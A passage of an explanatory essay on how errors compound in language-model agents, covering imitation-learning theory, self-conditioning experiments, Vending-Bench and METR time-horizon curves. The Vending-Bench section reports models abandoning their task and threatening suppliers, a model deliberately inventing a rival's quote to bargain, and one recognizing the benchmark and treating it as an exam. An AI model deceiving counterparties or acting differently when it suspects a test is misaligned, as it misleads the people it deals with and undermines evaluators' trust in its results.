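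I would call that a small amount of drift, because GPT-2 stayed within twice the straight line, while the quadratic ceiling for a few hundred tokens is a few hundred times the line. The way the software picks tokens doesn't change ε, but the same model drifted almost three times as much under one method as under another. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether exposure bias mattered, and Arora and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found language models could recover by themselves. We can infer little about current models from GPT-2's numbers.

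### Learning to recover

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help much. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found this with the racing game Super Tux Kart, where they trained a simple steering program on a person's laps of a floating track that a kart can fall off at any point. With plain behavior cloning, the number of falls per lap did not decrease as they collected more laps. The laps were all very similar, and none of them showed how to get back from the edge.

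Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes where the examples come from:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of these situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

The kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never after 15, with about a lap of new data per round. In Super Mario Bros., plain cloning left Mario stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get over one from right next to it. The interactive methods put Mario in that position, and the policy learned to get over the obstacle from there.

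How much this can help depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single bad action by the learner can cause if the expert takes over for the rest of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove that the learner's total extra cost is at most uεT, where ε is now its error rate in the situations it reaches itself.

The proof compares a sequence of runs. In the first, the expert acts at every step. In the second, the learner acts at step 1, in the third at steps 1 and 2, and so on until it acts throughout. The expert takes any remaining steps in each run. Giving the learner one more step adds cost only if its action there differs from the expert's, and then at most u. The T changes together add at most u(ε_1 + ... + ε_T), which is uεT.

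If an expert could always get back on course within three steps, u would be about 3, and a learner with an error rate of 0.1% would lose at most about 3 steps in a run of 1,000. Under the quadratic bound it could lose all 1,000. If some action ruins everything after it, u is about T and the bound is quadratic. Later papers call u the recoverability parameter, μ. For the hotel-booking program, μ is small because a programmer who took over after the bad patch could fix it in a turn or two. For an agent that can delete the only copy of a file the task needs, μ is as large as the rest of the run. Because μ is a maximum, one such action is enough to make the bound quadratic, even if the agent would rarely take it.

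Recoverability describes what an expert could repair, so a small μ doesn't help a learner that never learned the repair. DAgger therefore needs an expert who will say what to do in thousands of odd situations. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that on some tasks every learner's error grows with T², even if it can query the expert throughout training, because it eventually reaches a situation it has never seen and has no idea what the expert would do. They also find that a learner that knows in advance how the environment responds to every action can beat the quadratic rate if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. This gives a little theoretical support to LeCun's world models, though the proof is for tasks with a finite set of possible situations.

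### When cloning has no horizon penalty

For more than a decade, the usual lesson was that cloning's error grows as T² and that an interactive expert can reduce this to T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from how researchers had analyzed cloning. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models, which penalizes the learner by log(1/p) when it gives probability p to the expert's action.

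Their result needs two conditions. The class of policies the learner can represent has to contain the expert, so that some setting of the network's weights would copy the expert perfectly. And the total reward for a run has to stay below some fixed R however long the run is, as when there is a single reward for finishing the task. With m demonstrations, N candidate policies and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

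8R × ln(2N/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the run doesn't appear. For a million candidate policies and δ = 1%, about 15,300 demonstrations guarantee that the learner loses at most 1% of R, whether a run has 50 steps or 50,000.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. The older argument multiplies an error rate per step by T to bound the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run, while Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. The logarithmic losses of the steps add up to the logarithmic loss of the whole run, so training fits the probabilities of whole runs. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, because the two are in identical situations until they first disagree, so the bound still holds when the learner takes over.

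Under these conditions, the e in LeCun's formula can't be a constant. If the chance of any mistake is below 1% in runs of 50 steps and also in runs of 5,000, the average error rate per step has to be about a hundred times lower in the longer runs. This makes sense because longer demonstrations contain more examples of the same policy. But the theorem compares learners whose demonstrations are as long as their later runs. It gives no guarantee for a model that trained on runs of 50 steps and then has to act for 5,000, which is the case people usually worry about or hope for with agents.

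Real writers also don't always write the same thing in the same situation. For an expert who acts partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, under which halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the total reward is bounded, this guarantee still doesn't depend on the length of the run. If reward accrues at every step, the shortfall can grow with T even for a predictable expert.

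Their guarantee is compatible with Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case, where the learner may need a separate rule for every step. There, the log of the number of candidate policies, ln N, grows in proportion to the run length T. Language models use the same weights at every position, so their case is closer to the favorable one. Foster and colleagues also prove that, for policies that share weights, no interactive method can beat cloning on every problem, though DAgger may still help on particular ones.

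In the experiments, a trained network served as the expert, and a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, learned to copy it. Because the designs matched, the class of policies the second network could represent was guaranteed to contain the expert. Rewards were normalized so that their total didn't grow with the length of the run.

- In Walker2d, a simulation in which a stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, the gap to the expert was about the same at every length from 50 to 500 steps.
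- In the Atari game Beamrider the gap shrank somewhat as runs got longer, possibly because longer runs supply more data.
- In a driving game with obstacles, performance fell slightly with length.
- In the one language task, a small GPT-2-style model had to close all the open brackets of a string in the right order, and the gap grew with length.

Foster and colleagues explain the last result by saying that longer bracket strings are a harder task, which needs a more complex expert. As evidence, they show that the size of the expert network's weights grew with the length. The explanation is plausible, but the weights are only a rough stand-in for complexity. Even if it is right, length still hurt most in the most language-like of the four experiments, and longer tasks for real agents are often more complex too.

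Even when the class contains the expert, training on finite data leaves some error. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a GPT-2 model on web text and treated its output as an artificial language with known probabilities. They trained other models on a million sequences from this language. The new models gave too little probability to the language's own sequences, especially the rare ones, and tended to give too much to ill-formed sequences. More data reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

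### When the model cannot match its teacher

The condition that the class contains the expert is implausible for a language model. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a network of limited size that must represent the distribution of all text on the internet. They ask how well training does compared with the best model in the class, when even that model is imperfect. They measure this with the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and true distributions over whole sequences, which is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they don't overlap.

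Next-token training can provably produce a model that is further from the data distribution than the best available model by a factor proportional to the sequence length. If the best available model is at distance 0.001, training on sequences of 1,000 tokens can produce a model at a distance of order 1, even with unlimited data.

For example, suppose each question has exactly one right answer, 1,000 tokens long, and only two models are available.

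- Model A gives perfect answers to 999 questions in every 1,000. On the remaining question it gives each correct token a probability of only 50%, so it practically never gets the answer right.
- Model B gives every correct token on every question a probability of 99.93%.

Model A's average loss per question is 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 2, or 0.69. Model B's is 1,000 × ln(1/0.9993), which is also about 0.69. Next-token training therefore doesn't favor either model, although A gives a flawless answer 99.9% of the time and B only 50%. If A were slightly worse on its one bad question, B would have the lower loss and training would favor it. A perfect model would have a lower loss than both, so the problem doesn't arise when the model class contains the expert.

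Changing the loss for each token doesn't get around this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that minimizes a sum of token-by-token losses, there are problems on which its error is at least order T times the best model's. This result is weaker than it sounds, as they partly acknowledge, because the best model's distance from the truth in their construction is only 2 to the power −T. For 100 tokens this is less than 10^−30, and a hundred times that is still negligible. The construction also uses a separate rule for each position, which a language model does not. The factor of T under the ordinary logarithmic loss is more worrying because it doesn't depend on such tiny distances.

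Rohatgi and colleagues show that the training data contain enough information to avoid the loss. They use the ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares candidate models on whole sequences using a score with a fixed maximum. In the example above, Model A's one terrible answer would count once, however many tokens it had. The resulting model's distance is within a constant factor of the best available, whatever the sequence length. The method is impractical for large networks because it has to compare each candidate with whichever other candidate scores best against it.

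There may be no practical way to do as well. A proof for a simplified family of language models shows that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor from growing roughly like some power of the length T. Partial improvement is possible for a vocabulary of two tokens, where learning in blocks of K tokens cuts the factor to about T/K, but the computation rises steeply with K. These results concern the worst case, and nobody has shown that human text is anywhere near it.

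### Models that also learn from their own runs

After next-token training, developers also use reinforcement learning. The scores can come from automatic checks as well as people, and can cover whole runs as well as single answers. Because the model trains on its own output, it gets practice in the situations it creates. DAgger was designed to provide the same kind of practice, but with an expert's corrections instead of a score.

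Ross and Bagnell's proof covers any policy, so their bound still holds for a model trained this way, but it becomes a poor guide to the model's performance. Step 2 of the proof assumes that everything after the first mistake is lost, and a model that has practiced fixing its own mistakes should lose much less. Its error rate ε may even rise while its results improve, because a good action that the human expert wouldn't have taken counts as an error.

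Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task that shows the advantage of interactive learning. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but whatever the learner does first, the right correction at the second step is easy to learn. A pure imitator needs many demonstrations to learn the complicated pattern, while an interactive learner can skip it and learn the correction. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but coding seems similar, since writing a function correctly the first time is often harder than fixing it after a test fails. In a second example, the learner is also told how bad each possible action would be. This feedback helps enormously, but only if the learner can act and see where it ends up.

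Rohatgi and colleagues' barrier applies to sums of token-by-token losses, not to a score for a whole run. They leave open whether more general interactive methods can get past it. Even if they can, that wouldn't settle much about reinforcement learning, which aims for a high score rather than a match with the expert. How well the model then does depends on whether the score tracks real success and whether the practice runs resemble the later ones in length and kind, and the imitation theorems don't cover either condition.

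These results also don't cover tasks that nobody has demonstrated, because every quantity in them is relative to an expert. For tasks that do have an expert, the quadratic bound assumes the worst possible aftermath of a mistake. Only experiments can show whether a language model's error rate rises once its context contains one of its own mistakes, an effect known as self-conditioning.

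## Whether early mistakes make later ones more likely

A language model's mistakes could cluster for two reasons. Some runs may be harder than others and so contain most of the mistakes. Or one mistake may cause the next, because the model reads its own earlier output at every step. LeCun's caveat about independence covers both cases, but they have different consequences for how far an agent can get.

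### What dependence does to the arithmetic

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability q, averaged over all runs, and we know nothing about how the mistakes are related. The chance of at least one mistake in n steps can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, nq. It also can't be less than q, the chance of a mistake at the first step alone. The chance of a flawless run therefore lies between

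max(0, 1 − nq) and 1 − q

With q = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that is anywhere from 0 to 99.9%. Independence gives 37%.

The same error rate per step can leave almost every run flawless or none of them. Suppose a thousand runs of a thousand steps each contain a thousand mistakes in total. If one run makes a mistake at every step, the other 999 are flawless. If every run makes exactly one mistake, at a random step, none is flawless. The error rate is one in a thousand steps in both cases. When the error rate per step stays the same, clustering mistakes in fewer runs makes flawless runs more common than LeCun's formula predicts.

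When a mistake makes later ones more likely, the error rate rises after it. If an agent errs on 0.1% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% of steps after it, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But its error rate averaged over all steps is about 3.7%, and putting that average into the formula would give a chance of about 3 in 10^17.

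The extra mistakes caused by self-conditioning matter only if the run could have succeeded despite the first one. Suppose a run can succeed with up to three mistakes. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1%, about 98% of runs succeed. If the error rate instead jumps to 10% after the first mistake, only 38% succeed, because one mistake usually leads to dozens more.

### Planting mistakes in the transcript

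Watching an agent fail doesn't show whether its first mistake caused the later ones, since a hard task would produce both. An experimenter can find out by inserting mistakes deliberately. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task so simple that a small model can do one step almost perfectly.

The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and outputs the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−30), the right outputs are 12 and then −18. The experimenters supply all the knowledge and the plan, so the model can fail only in carrying out the plan.

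All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns in a row right. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn, so the rate must have risen in later turns.

Sinha and colleagues also graded each turn by itself, counting it as correct if the model added the new number properly to its running total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as runs went on, which left two possible causes, the growing length of the transcript and the mistakes in it.

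To separate them, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of those wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the planted answers were right, accuracy was still below its starting value, so length did some harm. This harm shrank with model size, and models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) were almost perfect. When some of the planted answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as the wrong share went up, even in larger models. Task difficulty can't explain this further drop, because the experimenters decided how many mistakes the transcript contained.

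Sinha and colleagues explain the effect much as Razied explains the chess games, saying that the most likely continuation of a page of bad sums is another bad sum. The same ability lets a model pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, and larger models are better at that, which would explain why making models larger doesn't solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues also connect the effect with a 2023 paper by Muru Zhang and colleagues on how hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, lead to more hallucinations.

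One false statement doesn't always lead to more. Sawtell-Rickson ran a small informal test on Llama 3, an open model from Meta, by starting a sentence with the claim that Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple. In one attempt the model continued with "Wait, no" and corrected the claim. In others it continued as if Zuckerberg ran some other company. Adding a line saying that a factual statement would follow made the model stricter. A false sentence could be fiction or a mistake, so the model has to infer from the context which one it is continuing.

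### Models that reason before answering

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out long reasoning before each answer and were trained with reinforcement learning to do this well. At turn 100, these models were about as accurate when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong as when every one was right.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may push a model toward getting the answer right and away from simply continuing the text. Or the model may work on each turn more or less afresh because the software deletes its reasoning from earlier turns. They read the reasoning and found no references to the earlier answers, which suggests the models were adding up all the words again from the beginning.

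That strategy works here because the transcript still contains everything needed to recompute the total. An agent that has emailed the wrong colleague can't undo the mistake by recomputing. But agents can often reread a file or rerun a test, and a model that habitually starts from the evidence should do better at that too. The result is strong for running sums, and it's a reasonable guess that it also holds for agents whose mistakes leave visible evidence.

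Other remedies helped less. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking the model to recheck its previous total at every turn helped the Gemma models early on, but it used up the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Rechecking hardly changed the results of the Qwen thinking models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking the old ones. Taking a majority vote over several attempts gave only a small gain. Deleting all but the most recent turns did help, because this task needs only the last total and the next word.

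Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Their 2025 figures were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. The formula H = ln(s) / ln(p) gives error rates of about 0.01% per word for GPT-5 and 0.19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models are now out of date, and the wide gap between models from the same year is a reason not to treat any of the numbers as a property of language models in general.

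### Accuracy that holds and then collapses

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the exponential decay in LeCun's formula on repetitive tasks with exactly one right answer. The tasks were moving every letter of a string one place along a short alphabet (ADBAA becomes BACBB), adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. The multiplication goes position by position but also requires keeping track of one overall factor. They gave five leading models of 2025 up to 100 problems at each length, without calculators or code execution.

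Accuracy stayed high on short problems, then dropped much faster than an exponential curve would. Curves with a sharper drop fit better than an exponential in all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell to 50% at lengths from 7 to 344 positions, all far shorter than a context window.

One formula that fits reasonably well is

P(correct) = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β₀ is the error rate at the start and α measures how fast it grows. If α is 1, this is the ordinary exponential. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10, which sounds like very little until it compounds. With α = 1.02 and accuracy of 50% at 100 positions, accuracy is 88% at 50 positions and below 0.01% at 200. The exponential through the same midpoint gives 71% and 25%. Three other formulas fit the data about as well, so the sharp drop is much better established than this particular equation for it.

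Accuracy falls faster than exponentially as problems get longer, so the chance of a first mistake per position rises with length. Either the model gets worse as it goes along or a longer problem is harder at every position. Hou and colleagues take the drop to mean that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. That may be true, but mistakes that cause more mistakes can't produce the drop on their own, because a single wrong letter already makes the answer wrong. Differences in difficulty between problems can't produce it either, because the hard ones would fail first, leaving the easier ones, and accuracy would fall more slowly than an exponential. Mistakes inside the hidden reasoning could still contribute if some are fixed before the answer and others spread.

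They don't establish the mechanism. They reproduce the drop with a model adapted from the physics of magnets, in which the correctness of every position interferes with that of every other. But they had to assume that the total interference grows with the square of the length. Under the scaling physicists normally use, the model shows no such drop.

LeCun's argument would not rule out long runs if the hazard rate fell toward zero, but here it rises as the run goes on. A constant rate estimated from short problems would therefore make long ones look far easier than they are.

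It also means that cutting a problem into pieces should help. With a constant error rate it wouldn't, because two flawless halves would be exactly as likely as one flawless whole. Hou and colleagues tested this on the operator strings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Even when the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash got every piece right, it combined them wrongly 18% of the time with two pieces and 24% with three.

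### Errors late in a run

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, looked for the same thing in 10,664 runs by nine models on four tasks. Three resemble the running sum: keeping account balances, following a variable through a series of reassignments, and applying a series of edits to a short string. In the fourth, the model follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link, and it can't plan the route because each link reveals only the next one.

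Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The first mistake tended to occur about a third of the way through, and runs rarely recovered from it. Mittal concludes that the hazard rate rises during a run.

Average accuracy can fall over a run even if the hazard rate, the chance of a first mistake at each step, is constant and the same for every run. If runs get most steps wrong after their first mistake, average accuracy falls as fewer runs remain on course, so the figures don't establish that the hazard rate rises. This reading also fits Mittal's other main result, that a constant-rate curve best described the success of whole runs in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Several of the remaining eight look like the collapse in Hou and colleagues' data, where strong models were nearly perfect up to some critical length. The string-editing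 task adds a complication, because one wrong edit spoils the string for every later step, however well the model applies the rest.

Mittal's projections show, apparently by accident, how much clustering can raise an average success rate. From a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, the paper projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but 0.61^8 is 2% and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The higher figures make sense only as something like an average over separate combinations, some nearly perfect and others almost certain to fail. Averaging the reliabilities before applying the formula badly underestimates how often the good combinations succeed.

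Mittal also tested whether long transcripts were the cause by giving some runs a shortened history with the current state carried forward. Success fell more steeply with length in those runs. Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result when they deleted old turns, but their task needed nothing from those turns. Mittal suspects that in the other tasks the deleted text included work the model still relied on. Trimming an agent's history could therefore remove an old mistake, but it could also remove a note the agent needed to notice the mistake.

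The models in this study, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old or small by 2026 standards. None was a leading reasoning model, the type that Sinha and colleagues found to be unaffected by its earlier mistakes.

### What simple tasks leave out

These tasks are useful because the experimenter knows the right answer at every step and can edit the history. Nobody can do that cleanly with an agent repairing a large program, because several plans may be correct and reasonable people could disagree about whether step 40 was a mistake.

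Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic benchmarks by reading annotated records of failed runs and finding agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household chores in text form. They warn that these judgments are subjective. A harder problem is that an agent may repeat a useless search because it has copied its own behavior or because it knows no better search, and the record looks the same either way. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often an agent made a mistake, noticed it and went on to succeed.

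Simple tasks probably exaggerate some dangers. A model with a tool for running code could shift a string of any length with one line, so the sharp drop in accuracy on letter replacement would hardly matter. The running-sum task counts a run as failed after one wrong total, even if the model corrects it on the next turn. But a mistake in these tasks is only a wrong line in a transcript, while a real agent's mistakes can change the files, accounts and messages it reads later. Even a model that ignores its own past answers may therefore be affected by its earlier mistakes.

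### The vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) falls somewhere between the two. It simulates a business in which an agent runs a vending machine over many days, and each part of the job is easy. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It emailed suppliers to order goods, told a second agent to stock the machine, and set the prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

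The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an average final net worth of $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried it. But its worst run ended at $476 without a sale. Every model had runs that failed, usually after the same small mistake. A supplier's email would give a delivery date, and the model would assume the goods had arrived that morning, when they might come later in the day. The second agent would then report that there was nothing to stock. A person would have waited or checked the storage again in the evening.

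In its shortest run, Sonnet responded by searching for a support team that didn't exist and then announcing that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of the account, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. The software kept prompting it to carry on, but it kept answering that the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini started writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the software couldn't execute, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

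A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old email, inferred from the date that the goods had arrived after it had tried to stock them, and then made some sales.

These runs look like self-conditioning. The first mistake was easy to repair, but the model spent hundreds of messages elaborating on it. Nobody planted the mistake, though, so the traces can't rule out that the model didn't know a delivery might arrive in the afternoon and would have misread every such email even from a clean start. A full memory is an unlikely cause, because across nine models the day sales stopped had almost no relation to the day the agent's memory filled up (a correlation of 0.17), and Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after that point.

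Newer models rarely fail this way. Andon Labs' page for the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, describes a simulated year of 3,000 to 6,000 messages, in which suppliers overcharge or go bankrupt and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of $15,515 over five runs, plus or minus $1,074. That margin is too small for any of the runs to have earned nothing, since a single such run would have made it at least a quarter of the average. The company reports that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse.

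In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The earlier Grok 4.3 had made $35. Andon Labs mentions in passing that models misremember prices all the time, so small mistakes are still common in these runs, but they no longer grow until the business fails. Much of the bad behavior Andon Labs now reports is deliberate, such as inventing a rival's quote to get a lower price.

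A wrong idea can still last a long time. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognized the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, which was partly right, since the published description of the benchmark mentions both. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It is unclear whether suspecting a test made it trade timidly, but this failure is much milder than closing the business after 18 days.

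## How success falls as tasks get longer

Vending-Bench gives every agent a job of the same length. Testing whether an agent's error rate is constant requires measuring how often it succeeds at tasks of many lengths, from very short to very long. The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and reports each agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

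### How METR measures a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method and reanalyze the data. The suite they study has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. A program marks each result as a success or a failure. METR pays professionals for timed attempts, usually about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid times, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate.

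The agent then gets about six independent runs at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization publishes its estimates. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls with length. The 50% horizon is the t at which P is one half. The odds of success are P / (1 − P), and under the formula every doubling of the length divides them by the same factor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its odds fell from 4:1 to 1:1 over about two doublings of the length, so each doubling roughly halved them.

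A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

The horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's, in August 2025, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR more often had to guess how long those take a person. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

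An agent that solves nearly every task leaves few failures to fit a curve to. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then decided the leading models' scores. METR (2026) enlarged the suite the next month but said it still had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. METR's newest update came out on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evaluations of models' abilities in AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

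The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating them as exact. If METR's times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The trend is less sensitive to these uncertainties than any single horizon is, since the doubling time, which METR put at about 131 days for models since 2023, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

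Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons are far too long to describe real work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. For the newest models, he extrapolates METR's horizons from a general index of benchmark scores. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

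Some of that gap could come from jobs that no agent could do. If 15% of the jobs that staff hand to an agent are impossible at any length, then 80% success overall requires 94% success on the rest. That raises the required odds of success from 4:1 to 16:1, which on a curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long. This factor of four is still well short of the gap of 33. Naam's other explanation is that benchmark builders choose tasks a program can score, and real work is messier. This probably explains a large part of the gap, since METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring is holistic instead of automatic.

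### A half-life for agents

METR's results allow a test of the premise that the error rate is constant, at least for this kind of task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the hazard rate to METR's original 170 tasks, counting it per minute of human time instead of per step. If the rate is the same at every minute, the chance of completing a task of length t is

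P(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. Ord calls T the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive atoms, which have the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long they have already lasted. With a half-life of 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have a 1.2% chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work.

This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. It offers a simple explanation of why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

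If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, a difference Ord considers within the noise.

Ord compared the curves by eye. The constant-hazard curve fitted some models better than METR's curve did and others worse. Overall it fitted about as well, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, where failing any one can make the whole task fail, and that the agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

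The human results didn't fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which predicts 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at repairing their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human curve averages over people of different ability, and that such an average falls more slowly than an exponential even if each person's hazard is constant.

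### A hazard that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, which is the study of how long things last before they fail:

P(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the result is Ord's curve. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for machine parts that wear out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls.

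On February 4, Ord announced in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he had changed his mind. Hamilton had found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, which convinced him. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. The values of k clustered around 0.6 and barely changed as models improved over the years, and the improvement came almost entirely from λ. For humans, k was about 0.37.

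Writing the curve in terms of the 50% horizon T gives P(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k), which makes the three cases easy to compare:

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Models (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The constant-hazard curve underestimates success on tasks longer than an agent's horizon and overestimates it on tasks much shorter than the horizon. If k is 0.6, an agent with a 10-hour horizon fails about one in six one-hour tasks, while the half-life formula gives one in fifteen. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better than the agent at very long tasks and worse at very short ones.

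With k = 0.6, the hazard rate drops to about 40% of its value with every tenfold increase in length, and it keeps falling toward zero. An opponent of LeCun's argument first had to show that the hazard rate falls toward zero, but this is not enough, because the exponent (t/T)^k still grows without limit. The chance of success therefore still goes to zero, though much more slowly than an exponential.

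The curve is least certain at its two ends. Hamilton found that METR's own formula fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two are nearly the same in the middle. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and k = 0.6, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at about 37 seconds of human work, so METR's would be around 12 minutes. Ord slightly favors the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but his main conclusion is that nobody knows the 99% horizon, even though much useful work needs that level of reliability.

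METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. A handful of broken tasks would also outnumber the real failures, because an agent with a true success rate of 99% fails only about two tasks in a suite of 228.

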